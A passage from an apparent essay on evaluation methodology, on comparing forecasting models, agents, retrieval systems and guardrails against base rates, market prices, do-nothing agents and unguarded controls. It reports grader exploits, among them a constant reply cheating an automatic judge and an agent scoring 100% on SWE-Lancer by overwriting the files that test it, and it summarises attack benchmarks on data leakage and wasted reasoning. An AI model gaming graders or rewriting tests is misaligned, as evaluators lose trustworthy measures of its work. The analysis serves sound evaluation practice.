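The breakdown also shows why raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Opus's skill against the base rate was about the same on the earlier questions (11%) as on the later ones (10%), but its Brier score improved from 0.207 to 0.193. The base-rate score also fell, from 0.233 to 0.215, because the later outcomes were more lopsided. Without that baseline, the raw scores would suggest that Opus forecast unfamiliar events better than events it might remember.

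Li and colleagues compute the study's base rate from the outcomes that the models are trying to predict, which gives it an advantage no real forecaster would have. The breakdown allows a rough estimate of that advantage. If "yes" was the rarer outcome in both periods, about 37% of the earlier questions and 31% of the later ones resolved "yes". Forecasting the later questions with the earlier rate would have worsened the score by about 0.003, which is small compared with the Claude models' leads of 0.024 to 0.033.

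The dates are a bigger problem. The paper lists training cutoffs after 30 June 2025 for three of the four Claude models (Sonnet 4.5 in July, Opus 4.6 in August and Sonnet 4.6 in January 2026). Sonnet 4.6 answered 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions, but about 480 of them resolved between the two Sonnet models' cutoffs, so its training data could have contained the answers. This doesn't seem to have helped it, since it did no better than Sonnet 4.5 on the questions both answered. Still, only Opus 4.1 and the two Qwen models were tested entirely on events after their training.

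Developers have also released newer models since, and a forecaster with access to news would be a different configuration. Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices or expert forecasters. A skill of 14% might be close to the most anyone could achieve from the questions alone, or it might be a small fraction of that maximum.

### Whose base rate to use

A single base rate for all 1,500 questions ignores differences between categories such as sport and weather. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather questions and 0.195 on sport, and Li and colleagues conclude from such gaps that the type of event matters more than the choice among the Claude models. But always forecasting 15% would also score about 0.126 on weather if 15% of those questions resolved "yes". Without a base rate for each category, readers can't tell whether Sonnet forecasts the weather well or whether most weather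 questions resolved the same way.

Splitting the questions into groups makes the base rate harder to beat. If group *g* contains a share $w_g$ of the questions and has its own base rate $b_g$, then

$$b(1-b) = \sum_g w_g\, b_g(1-b_g) + \sum_g w_g (b_g - b)^2.$$

The left side is the score of the overall base rate, and the first sum on the right is the score of the group base rates. The last sum is therefore the improvement from knowing only which group a question belongs to. For example, if one person is in a good mood on 90% of days and another on 10%, the overall rate is 50% and scores 0.25, while the two personal rates score 0.09. A program that only recognises which person it has been given could have 64% skill against the overall rate and none against the personal rates.

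In *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers*, Żatuchin (2026) repeatedly put 54 versions of buyers' questions about business software to Gemini 3.1 Pro and forecast which brands the next answers would mention. All the forecasts below concern the same 648 outcomes, which Żatuchin collected an hour and a half after the earlier answers.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.2500 |
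| Overall share of brands mentioned | 0.2355 |
| Each brand's own share | 0.1131 |
| Each brand's history on that particular question | 0.0599 |

Unlike the Polymarket base rate, these rates were fixed before the outcomes existed. The question-level forecast has 75% skill against the overall rate but 47% against each brand's own rate. A company could truthfully advertise that its method, scoring 0.11, halves the error of the overall rate, even though simply counting each brand's past mentions would do as well.

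Even 0.0599 was easy to beat. Żatuchin's question-level forecast pulled each probability towards the brand's average, but the model's answers hardly changed between runs. Eight hours later, a rule that predicted the share of six earlier answers that mentioned the brand, kept between 5% and 95%, scored 0.0259, while the question-level forecast scored 0.0587 on the same outcomes. The simpler rule also had more and newer data, which may explain part of its advantage. The study covers one provider's models, and its author works for a company in this field, but the comparison between baselines doesn't depend on either.

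*Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning* (DeMasi, Kording and Recht, 2017) examined programs that predict people's stress or happiness from data such as their phone's location. A population baseline predicts the same mood for everyone every day, while a personal baseline predicts each person's own average mood. Because people differ from one another much more than they vary from day to day, the personal baseline can explain over 80% of the variance in some mood measures, even though it can't detect when a patient is having an unusually bad week.

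DeMasi and colleagues trained standard prediction programs on two public datasets, one of 15 students and the other of 31 people from a university community. Programs fitted to each individual easily beat the population baseline but did not reliably beat the personal baseline. When predicting whether a student would have a stressful day, the program was wrong 29.09% of the time and the personal baseline was wrong 29.19% of the time.

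To make this comparison routine, DeMasi and colleagues propose a measure called user lift, which is the personal baseline's error minus the program's error, calculated for each person and then averaged. The average lift ranged from −2.17 to 1.82 percentage points in three yes/no tasks, and was slightly negative in three tasks that involved predicting a level of stress or happiness. None of the six averages was significantly above zero. Yet in their review of similar published studies, about 77% left out the personal baseline.

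DeMasi and colleagues' own experiment was small, and the participants were not patients. People with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would give a program more to predict. The personal baseline also had a slight advantage, because DeMasi and colleagues calculated it from each person's whole record, including the days the programs had to predict. Each person had at least 30 days of data, so leaving out one day would rarely have changed their most frequent mood.

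An evaluator should choose the base rate that the system's users could work out without the system. For an app that follows a patient for months, this is the patient's own average. A tool that screens people on their first visit has no personal history to use, so the population rate is the right baseline. A forecasting product that covers elections and sport should have to beat the past rate for each kind of question.

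Very fine groups create a different problem, because a rate based on few past cases is mostly noise. If an evaluator estimates *b* from *n* independent past cases, the error in the estimate adds *b*(1 − *b*)/*n* to the expected Brier score. With a true rate of 30% and ten past cases, the addition is 0.021, nearly as large as Opus 4.6's entire lead over the base rate. The baseline then looks weaker than it should. A common remedy is to pull small groups towards the overall rate. For a brand with *m* mentions in *n* past answers and an overall rate *g*, Żatuchin used

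$$\frac{m + 20g}{n + 20},$$

which treats every brand as if it had 20 extra answers at the overall rate. A brand with only a few real answers stays near *g*, and one with hundreds is almost unaffected. Beyond this point the baseline starts to become a small trained model.

### The market price as an informed reference

Beating a base rate shows that a system has information about the individual questions. Testing whether it has more information than people already do requires a stronger baseline, such as a prediction market price, which reflects what many traders know. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

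In Foresight Arena, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov subtract the agent's Brier score from the market's and call the result the Alpha Score. Suppose the market price implies a 60% chance, the agent forecasts 80% and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the Alpha Score is 0.12. An agent that copies the price always scores 0, however accurate the price is, so an agent must improve on the price to get a positive average.

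Such improvements are hard to detect. Let *m* be the market's probability, *p* the agent's and *o* the outcome. The Alpha Score on one question is

$$(m-o)^2 - (p-o)^2 = m^2 - p^2 - 2o(m-p).$$

Only *o* is random here, so if the event has probability *q*, the variance is 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*m* − *p*)². Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume evenly balanced events and a typical gap of 15 points between agent and market. A one-sided test at the 5% level then needs about 350 resolved questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. The leaderboard in their paper names real models, but its results are simulated, so it is not evidence of how well those models forecast.

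The paper cites published results from ForecastBench, an earlier benchmark, as real reference points. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.096 there, and the general public scored 0.121. The best language models of the time scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecast. The questions were different, so comparing these scores with Sonnet 4.5's 0.186 does not show that superforecasters make half the error.

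An evaluator can place a system's score between those of the base rate and the market price if all three are scored on the same questions. If the market price had scored 0.150 on the Polymarket questions (an invented figure), Sonnet 4.5 would have covered (0.216 − 0.186)/(0.216 − 0.150) = 45% of the distance from the base rate to the market. This is easier to interpret than 14% skill, which is measured against a perfect score that nobody can expect on events that are truly uncertain.

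The market price must come from the time when the system makes its forecast. Foresight Arena uses the price at the deadline for submitting forecasts, since a price from the final minutes before an event resolves is often close to 0 or 1, and nobody could have matched it earlier. Timing matters even more for a model without access to news. If its training data ended months before the question opened, it may lose to the market only because traders had seen more recent news. Prices in markets with little trading are also less trustworthy, and Foresight Arena plans to select the busiest markets.

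### Agents that do nothing

An unskilled agent's score depends on the grader, so the evaluator usually has to run the baseline to measure it. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran one on tau-bench, which tests agents as customer-service representatives who change bookings or orders in a database. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o, a capable model when the benchmark came out, passed 35%.

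The do-nothing agent passed because some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket, finds the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. The grader compares the final database with the expected one and, on some tasks, checks that the reply contains required text. The tasks with forbidden requests had no required text, so an agent that never read the request got the same mark as one that refused for the right reason. Only 6% of the retail tasks were of this kind, and the do-nothing agent passed 6% of all retail tasks.

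A fair test of customer service includes forbidden requests, so a do-nothing score above zero is not a flaw in itself, but it changes how the total should be interpreted. Suppose 38 of every 100 airline tasks need no change to the database and 62 need one. The GPT-4o agent's 35 passes could all come from the first group, which would mean it never completed a booking change. They could also all come from the second, which would mean it completed 56% of the changes and failed every task that needed none. To distinguish these possibilities, the evaluator must report the two groups separately, and should require the agent to explain each refusal.

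Repeating the test does not remove the problem. Tau-bench also reports the share of tasks that an agent passes in all of several attempts, a measure meant to reward consistency. Ordinary agents score lower on it as the number of attempts grows, but the do-nothing agent still scores 38%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy, an agent that prints the entire database in its reply. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because on a few more tasks the grader only checks that the answer contains the right text. On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, the grader is partly a language model, and it accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

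These results describe the benchmarks as they stood in 2025, and Zhu and colleagues caution that later revisions may behave differently. Anyone quoting a tau-bench score should run the do-nothing agent on the same version. The run takes minutes and needs no model.

Graders that compare two replies are vulnerable as well. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a language model as a judge to choose between a system's reply and a reference reply to the same instruction. A judge that chose at random would give every system a win rate of 50%. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), a system that gave the same irrelevant reply to every instruction reached a win rate of 86.5%, after the benchmark corrected for reply length. That reply was designed to cheat, so the result shows how high a system without skill can score, and an ordinary constant reply might score much lower. An evaluator who relies on an automatic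 judge should still test a constant reply and an empty one.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to make such tests standard practice. Its first part covers whether only an agent with the intended ability can solve a task, and its second covers whether the grader recognises success correctly. The third covers what a benchmark's report should contain, including results from a baseline without AI, such as human experts, and from a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, six reported a baseline without AI. Only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, reported a baseline similar to a trivial agent, using a search engine.

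A trivial agent exposes only the flaws that its own behaviour triggers. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by overwriting the files that test its work. An agent that does nothing would not expose this flaw. A score of zero also does not establish that the grader is sound. On BIRD, a benchmark in which systems write database queries, the do-nothing agent scored 0%, as it should, but 11.65% of the reference answers in a sample of 500 tasks were wrong, so the grader could still reject a correct query.

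## Standalone-model controls: what the agent adds to the model inside it

An agent can beat every naive baseline even if the model inside it would have scored as well alone. A standalone control checks for this by removing some or all of what surrounds the model, depending on the claim being tested.

| Question | Control | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole system help? | One call to the same model, without tools | Tools, scaffold and extra computing combined |
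| Does this scaffold help? | The same model and tools in a minimal loop | Whatever the scaffold adds to plain tool use |
| Does collaboration help? | One agent with the same tools, information and budget | Dividing the work and exchanging messages |
| Do the documents help? | The same system without retrieval | The content of the documents |

A minimal loop is the simplest program that lets a model use tools. It gives the model the task, runs whichever tool the model calls, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats until the model outputs a final answer. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and putting the relevant passages in the prompt.

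Comparing an agent with a single call to its model overstates what the scaffold does. The invented company's agent had a task completion rate 27 percentage points higher than a single call, but a minimal loop with the same tools might have produced most of that gain.

Agents also make more model calls and process more text than a model that is called once. A fair control needs a similar number of calls and amount of text, because extra calls can raise a score without any planning or teamwork.

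### More tries as a rival explanation

Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question several times and combining the answers by a fixed rule, such as a majority vote.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions. If 11 answers are independent, the majority is right with probability

$$\sum_{j=6}^{11}\binom{11}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,11-j} \approx 0.75.$$

An agent that makes 11 calls and scores 72% would beat the single call by 12 points but do worse than a vote that needs no scaffold.

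The gain is larger when a program can check the answers. Suppose a model writes code that solves 30% of tasks, and tests reveal whether each attempt works. With five independent tries, at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-0.3)^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If a coding agent runs the tests, revises its program up to four times and solves 70% of the tasks, we still don't know that revising helps, because starting again from scratch might have worked better.

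Real gains are usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If it always gets the same 60% of questions right and the same 40% wrong, a vote of 11 still scores 60%. Voting can even lower the score. A model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half also averages 60%, but a vote of 11 scores only 54%, because voting favors the answer the model usually gives, which is wrong on the harder half.

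With a reliable checker, extra tries can't lower the score, but uneven difficulty still shrinks the gain. If the model solves a fifth of the coding tasks 90% of the time and the rest 15% of the time, it again averages 30%, but five tries raise its score to 65% instead of 83%. An unreliable checker also shrinks the gain. In the original example with equally hard tasks, if the tests also pass one wrong program in ten and the evaluator submits the first program that passes, the success rate falls from 83% to 73%.

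In published results, voting improves accuracy by less than it would if the answers were independent. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares single answers, votes and debates among copies of a model. Averaging over that paper's 14 combinations of model and benchmark, *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an accuracy of 67.0% for a single run and 74.7% for a vote of five. Five independent answers, each with a 67% chance of being right, would produce a correct majority about 80% of the time. An evaluator should therefore run the repeated-sampling control instead of calculating its score from the single-call accuracy.

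The control must also choose its answer using only information available to the agent. Picking the best of five answers with the benchmark's answer key shows what the model can produce, but no user could choose that way, because users don't have the key.

### Matching by calls, tokens, money or time

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor et al., 2024) already argued that agent evaluations should control for cost. But "budget" can mean several things, and a control that matches the agent's budget in one sense may fall short in another.

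Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Consider an invented debate in which three agents each answer three times, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the other two agents' latest answers. Every prompt has 500 tokens before those answers are added, and every answer has 500 tokens. The debate makes nine calls. If it has *K* agents and *T* rounds, and answers make up a share *r* of the tokens in a single call, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that it uses as many tokens as

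$$KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers. Here that is 9 + 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 15. If the company that runs the model charges five times as much for a token it writes as for one it reads, the debate costs as much as 11 independent answers.

| Resource matched | Independent answers the control may use |
|---|---|
| Calls | 9 |
| Money | 11 |
| Tokens | 15 |
| Time | Three batches of any size |

Matching the debate and the control on elapsed time lets the control generate the most answers, because the debate's rounds must run one after another, while independent answers can run in parallel. The hardware determines how many can run at once.

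Matching tokens suits a claim about method when both configurations use the same model. It works poorly across models, because a token from a large model takes much more computing than one from a small model. A buyer will care more about money, although prices change and discounts for repeated text can make one design cheaper. Time may matter most when customers are waiting for an answer. An evaluator can choose one resource for the main comparison before the run and still report the others.

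The resources used often don't need to be exactly equal. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a one-directional rule. A claim that collaboration beats a particular control requires the control to have used at least as much of the matched resource. A claim that collaboration has no advantage over a single model's best use of the same budget requires the control to match or beat it while using no more. Suppose a debate uses no more calls than nine independent answers, but more tokens. If the debate wins, the comparison is fair on calls but not on tokens. If it loses, matching the tokens could only have made the control stronger or left it unchanged, provided the evaluator may leave part of the budget unspent.

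### One agent against several

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this approach to tables from nine published studies. In 123 comparisons where the study also reported repeated sampling, a multi-agent system beat a single call. In 53 of these, it no longer led when compared with repeated sampling. Most of those 53 leads over the single call were small enough to be noise. Against repeated sampling or a budget-matched control, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. However, six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these results do not show how often collaboration fails in the literature as a whole.

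*Debate or Vote* shows that the conclusion about debate depends on the control. Debate averaged 71.5%, which is 4.5 points better than a single run but about 3 points worse than a vote on the agents' initial answers. Debate also has to generate those answers, so the vote used less compute.

Debate may add little because agents can persuade each other in either direction. Suppose each round turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability *a* and a right answer into a wrong one with probability *b*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy then moves towards

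$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, this is 67%. Agents that start at 60% improve, and agents that start at 75% get worse. Real persuasion also depends on how many other agents agree, which this simple model doesn't include.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tests debate on 23 small language models, with three agents and three rounds. Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 6.6 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A vote of nine independent answers removed both advantages. The vote used as many calls as the debate but did not reread a growing transcript, so giving it as many tokens as the debate would probably not have restored debate's advantage.

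*MADIAVE* (2025) provides a counterexample, in which debate beat voting at inferring product attributes that the listings do not state. Two agents debating for five rounds scored 87.9%, a vote of ten answers scored 86.7%, and a single call scored 85.7%. Debate and voting again used the same number of calls, but debate used more tokens. The extra tokens could account for some of its 1.2-point lead, although more votes might not have closed the gap.

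In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) controlled a different resource, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested one agent and five multi-agent designs under the same reasoning-token caps, using two sets of questions that require several facts. The multi-agent designs included debate, specialist roles and a planner that divides the question into steps. The table gives accuracy averaged over four models and both sets.

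| Cap on thinking tokens | One agent | Range of the five multi-agent designs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 28.0% to 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 33.3% to 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% to 42.3% |

At 100 tokens, four of the five designs beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because so small a cap leaves no room for useful reasoning. The cap also excludes prompts and final answers, so a multi-agent system may have done some of its reasoning in the messages between agents. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads clearly, and at 10,000 most designs have almost caught up.

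A system may use fewer tokens than its cap allows. On the harder question set, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent's visible reasoning averaged fewer than 300 tokens, about half as many as the step-by-step design used. The single agent still scored higher, 33% to 29%. Under the one-directional rule, its lower token use strengthens the result, though Tran and Kiela warn that their token counts for Gemini are approximate.

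Tran and Kiela argue in favor of a single agent because messages written from a context cannot contain more information about the answer than the context itself. By this argument, several agents can outperform one only if the single agent uses its context badly or if they receive extra computing. Tran and Kiela tested the first condition by replacing parts of the context with random tokens. The single agent did better when they replaced 30%, but the step-by-step multi-agent design was clearly better at 70%. Their experiments did not include tools, so they don't show whether dividing tool use among agents helps.

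Collaboration has a clearer purpose when each agent knows something the others do not. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, clues about which of four candidates to choose. The clues that all five shared favoured a wrong candidate, while the clues divided among them favoured the right one. Debate found the right candidate on 18.2% of 200 items, compared with 7.7% for a vote among agents with the same partial clues, but both did worse than random guessing, which would have scored 25%. A single call that received all the clues scored 92.5%, with about a thirtieth of the debate's tokens.

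The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which the agents read messages from unrelated items. It scored 24.8%, higher than the real debate, so the real debate's lead over the vote is poor evidence that the agents exchanged useful information. The single call with all the clues is the right control if a user could put them in one prompt. If privacy rules kept the clues separate, the vote would be the relevant comparison.

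### Five ways to coordinate a forecast

The same problem affects comparisons between multi-agent designs. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 in five configurations to forecast 100 Polymarket questions, all of which resolved after the model's training data ended. The agents had the same tools and could see each market's price history, but their web searches returned nothing.

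| Configuration | Brier score | Tokens per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research, analysis and forecast in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 | $0.36 |
| Three independent forecasts, averaged | 0.159 | 15,362 | $0.10 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until the agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 | $0.10 |

The sequence of three agents has the best score but uses 3.6 times as many tokens as averaging three forecasts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did not test a token-matched control, which would average about 11 forecasts. They say in their introduction that they held the token budget constant, but explain in their methods that the only common limit was on the output of each call. They treat total token use as a result of each design and report it, so readers can at least see the imbalance.

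Eleven forecasts might not have been much better than three. If the forecasts' errors have equal variance and correlation ρ, averaging *N* forecasts reduces the error variance to a fraction

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}$$

of its original value. With an invented correlation of 0.8, three forecasts leave 87% of the variance and 11 leave 82%. Copies of one model that read the same price history could easily have errors this strongly correlated.

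Paired tests on the questions that all five configurations completed found no significant difference between any two. The smallest of the ten p-values was 0.075 before correction for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that confirming the gap between the sequence and the averaged forecasts would take roughly 2,000 questions or more.

None of the five configurations is a single agent, so the study cannot show whether collaboration helps. It does include the market price, which scored 0.152. An agent that repeated the latest price it saw would have matched the best design at almost no cost.

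### With and without documents

Switching off retrieval shows whether the documents help, and how much they help depends on what the model already knows. Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, chose a subject that a model was unlikely to know. With the help of a language model and a human reviewer, they wrote 585 German questions about the fictional world of *The Dark Eye*, a role-playing game, each answerable from a single section of the game's source books. An agent built on a small Qwen3 model could search the books several times before answering, and a larger Qwen3 model rated each answer from 1 to 5.

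Without retrieval, the small model averaged 1.34 and received the lowest rating on 478 questions. With retrieval, its average ranged from 3.41 to 3.90, depending on how Hauck and colleagues divided the books into passages and which language the model reasoned in. They compared each retrieval configuration with no retrieval, question by question, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for matched pairs, and every p-value was below 10⁻⁷⁰.

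Such a small p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation for the gain of more than two points, but the gain doesn't show how much retrieval helps in general. The same search tool might add almost nothing on questions that the model could answer from memory. The low score without retrieval confirms that the model needs the books, so later comparisons between retrieval methods measure how well the system finds and reads passages.

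Those comparisons give much smaller differences. When Hauck and colleagues let the model reason as it normally does, dividing the books by section instead of into equal lengths raised the average from 3.64 to 3.72, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.26). A company selling the section-based method could compare it with no retrieval and advertise a gain of 2.4 points, even though ordinary retrieval provides nearly all of that gain.

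The rating model gave the same rating as a researcher on 66% of the 50 answers they both rated, and it sometimes gave a correct answer the lowest mark. These faults are unlikely to have created the large gap, because human experts also found one. Three experts on the game rated answers to 30 harder questions without knowing which configuration had produced each answer. The larger model without retrieval averaged 1.19, while the smaller model with retrieval averaged between 2.78 and 3.01.

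Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) found in *HINDCAST* that documents can also mislead models in forecasting. They took 216 Polymarket questions with known outcomes and let models search an archive of Reddit posts from before each question closed, so that the search couldn't find the answer in later reports. The control was one call to the same model without retrieval. All nine models predated the test period, and each configuration was run five times.

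Retrieval improved the Brier score for eight of the nine models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative improvement, from 0.234 to 0.179. Three models beat the constant 50% forecast's score of 0.25 without retrieval, and six did with it. Llama 3.2 3B improved from 0.375 to 0.292 but was still worse than the constant forecast, which is a reason to keep the naive baseline in the report even when a better control is available.

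The average also hides large differences between topics. For eight models with detailed records, Ye and colleagues counted the questions on which the retrieval agent corrected a wrong forecast and subtracted those on which it turned a right one wrong. The result was +16 for sport and +12 for awards, but −31 for entertainment. Most of the entertainment questions asked whether a song would top the Billboard chart, and nearly all resolved "no". Models without retrieval stayed close to that base rate. With retrieval, they found fans' excitement about new songs and treated it as evidence.

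Retrieval can also lower accuracy while improving the Brier score. With Llama 3.1 8B, the agent corrected 64 of the standalone model's wrong calls but reversed 91 of its correct ones. The Brier score still improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because the agent stated its wrong calls less confidently.

Two features of the design probably favour retrieval. Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which an automated search had found strong evidence in the archive, so the gain may be smaller on ordinary questions. The retrieval agent also makes several calls to write queries, reflect on the evidence and label it, while the control makes one, so part of the gain could come from the extra computing. A closer control would run the same loop with a search tool that returns nothing, as Nechepurenko and Shuvalov did with web search to keep the prompts comparable. This control would still process less text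 than the retrieval agent, so an evaluator might add repeated forecasts until both use the same amount of computing.

### When the task needs tools

One objection to the single-call control is that some tasks are impossible without tools. A model without database access cannot change a booking, however capable it is, so comparing it with an agent shows only that the task needs that access.

This objection is right if the claim is about the scaffold. The minimal loop addresses it by keeping the agent's tools and permissions and removing only what the scaffold adds, such as a planner, a separate memory or a second agent that reviews the work. If the full agent completes 68% of tasks and the minimal loop 65%, the scaffold adds 3 percentage points, regardless of what a single call without tools would score. The single call is still useful for deciding whether to build an agent at all.

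A minimal loop can be unfair if it removes abilities that the model normally has. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an example from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as it does in its products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it identifies the settings it changed.

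ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, now reports both kinds of result. Its Standard harness gives every model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context management. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, this means preserving hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations. The table gives some of the September 2026 scores on the semi-private games and the total cost of each run, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

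| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |

Astra's 62.7% figure can be compared with other models' results on the Standard harness. It does not measure the model without a scaffold, because the harness still manages the game and the notes. The 99.9% figure shows what Astra can do with its developer's context management, which is closer to how customers use it. Someone choosing a model for a product would want the equivalent of the 99.9% figure for every candidate, each tested with its own provider's settings.

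To estimate what the adapter adds for Astra, an evaluator should compare scores at the same reasoning effort. The difference is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Subtracting 62.7 from 99.9 gives 37 points, but those scores come from different effort levels, so the difference reflects changes in both harness and effort. Extra spending cannot explain the gain, because the adapter runs cost less at every effort level.

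Comparing one model's adapter score with another model's Standard score does not separate the effect of the model from that of the adapter. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure, which news coverage compared with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the like-for-like improvement was about 55 points instead of 92.

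ARC Prize also tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. Astra built maze solvers and other programs for individual games. ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

An evaluator building a minimal loop should therefore keep the model's normal context management unless that is the component under test. If the loop discards the model's reasoning, a scaffold that preserves it would get credit for something the developer already provides. When testing a new way to manage context, the developer's default is the control, and a loop that discards the reasoning can serve as an additional, weaker baseline.

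## Unguarded-agent controls: what a safeguard changes

Unlike the other things that surround a model, a guardrail is meant to stop some of what the agent would otherwise do. Testing one therefore requires running both attacks and ordinary tasks with and without the guardrail, which gives four measurements. In the invented company's test, the guardrail lowered attack success from 30% to 6% and ordinary task success from 68% to 62%. The guarded agent failed 38% of the ordinary tasks, but the unguarded agent failed 32%, so the guardrail accounts for only 6 points of the failure rate.

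The company tested equal numbers of attacks and tasks, but real traffic usually contains far fewer attacks. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then over 100,000 requests this guardrail prevents 24 successful attacks and causes about 6,000 ordinary tasks to fail. It is then worth having only if a successful attack does at least as much damage as 250 failed tasks. That may well be true of an agent that can change customers' accounts, but it is probably false of one that drafts newsletters.

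### What the model resists by itself

An unguarded agent still has its model's own resistance to attacks, so a guardrail can add less to some models than to others. Kachuee and colleagues tested MAS-Guard, their three-part guardrail, with three agent models on six benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the guardrail's effect depended almost entirely on the model.

| Agent model | OmniLeak, unguarded → guarded | OverThink, unguarded → guarded |
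|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.1% → 0.0% | 34.5% → 0.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 0.1% → 0.1% | 36.6% → 0.0% |
| Grok-4.3 | 16.3% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

OmniLeak tests whether attackers can extract private records from a team of agents, and its score is the average severity of the exposure. OverThink tests whether an attacker can make a model waste large amounts of reasoning on a simple question.

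OmniLeak could not have shown whether a guardrail works with GPT-5.6-Terra, because even a perfect one would have improved the result by only 0.1 points. An evaluator who ran only the guarded agent would have seen 0.0% and might have reported complete protection. The attacks do work against Grok-4.3, so the benchmark is usable with some models but not all. Running the unguarded agent before setting up any guardrail shows whether there is anything to prevent.

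A benchmark that leaves no room for improvement on attacks can still show whether a safeguard hurts performance on ordinary tasks. On OmniLeak's ordinary tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded 65.2% of the time without a guardrail, 61.6% with MAS-Guard and 40.4% with ToolSafe, a rival that checks each tool call. With either guardrail, a company using this model for this kind of work would have completed fewer tasks and gained almost no benefit.

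Counting blocked attacks would overstate the guardrail's effect. Suppose 60 of the 200 attacks succeeded without the guardrail and 12 succeeded with it, a drop of 48, but the guardrail blocked 68. Apart from random variation between runs, the other 20 blocked attacks would have failed anyway, because the model would have refused them or the agent would have failed to carry them out.

Measuring the effect of refusals requires a version of the model without them. Suppose attacks on that version succeed 50% of the time without the guardrail and 9% with it. The refusals then lower attack success by 20 points without the guardrail (from 50% to 30%) but by only 3 points with it (from 9% to 6%). Anyone reporting "the effect of refusals" therefore has to specify whether the guardrail was in place.

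The same comparison applies to a system card, the document in which a laboratory describes a new model and its safety tests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* argues for publishing results both with and without safeguards. The result with safeguards describes what customers face, and the result without them describes what an attacker gains by getting past them. The laboratory also has to specify whether it removed the refusals, the external classifiers or both, so that readers can tell what caused the difference. It should also report how many harmless requests each version turned away, since otherwise the safeguards appear to have no downside.

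### Blocking without judgement

Two further controls test whether a guardrail stops the right things. One blocks everything, so its attack success is 0%. Its task success is also 0% if the evaluator counts stopped tasks as failures.

The other control stops the same share of episodes as the guardrail, but picks them at random. If the unguarded agent has attack success *A* and task success *U*, stopping a random share *s* of episodes leaves

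$$(1-s)A \quad\text{and}\quad (1-s)U.$$

The invented guardrail stopped 68 attacks and 12 ordinary tasks, or 20% of all 400 episodes. Stopping 20% of episodes at random would lower attack success from 30% to 24% and task success from 68% to 54%. The guardrail does better on both measures, with 6% attack success and 62% task success.

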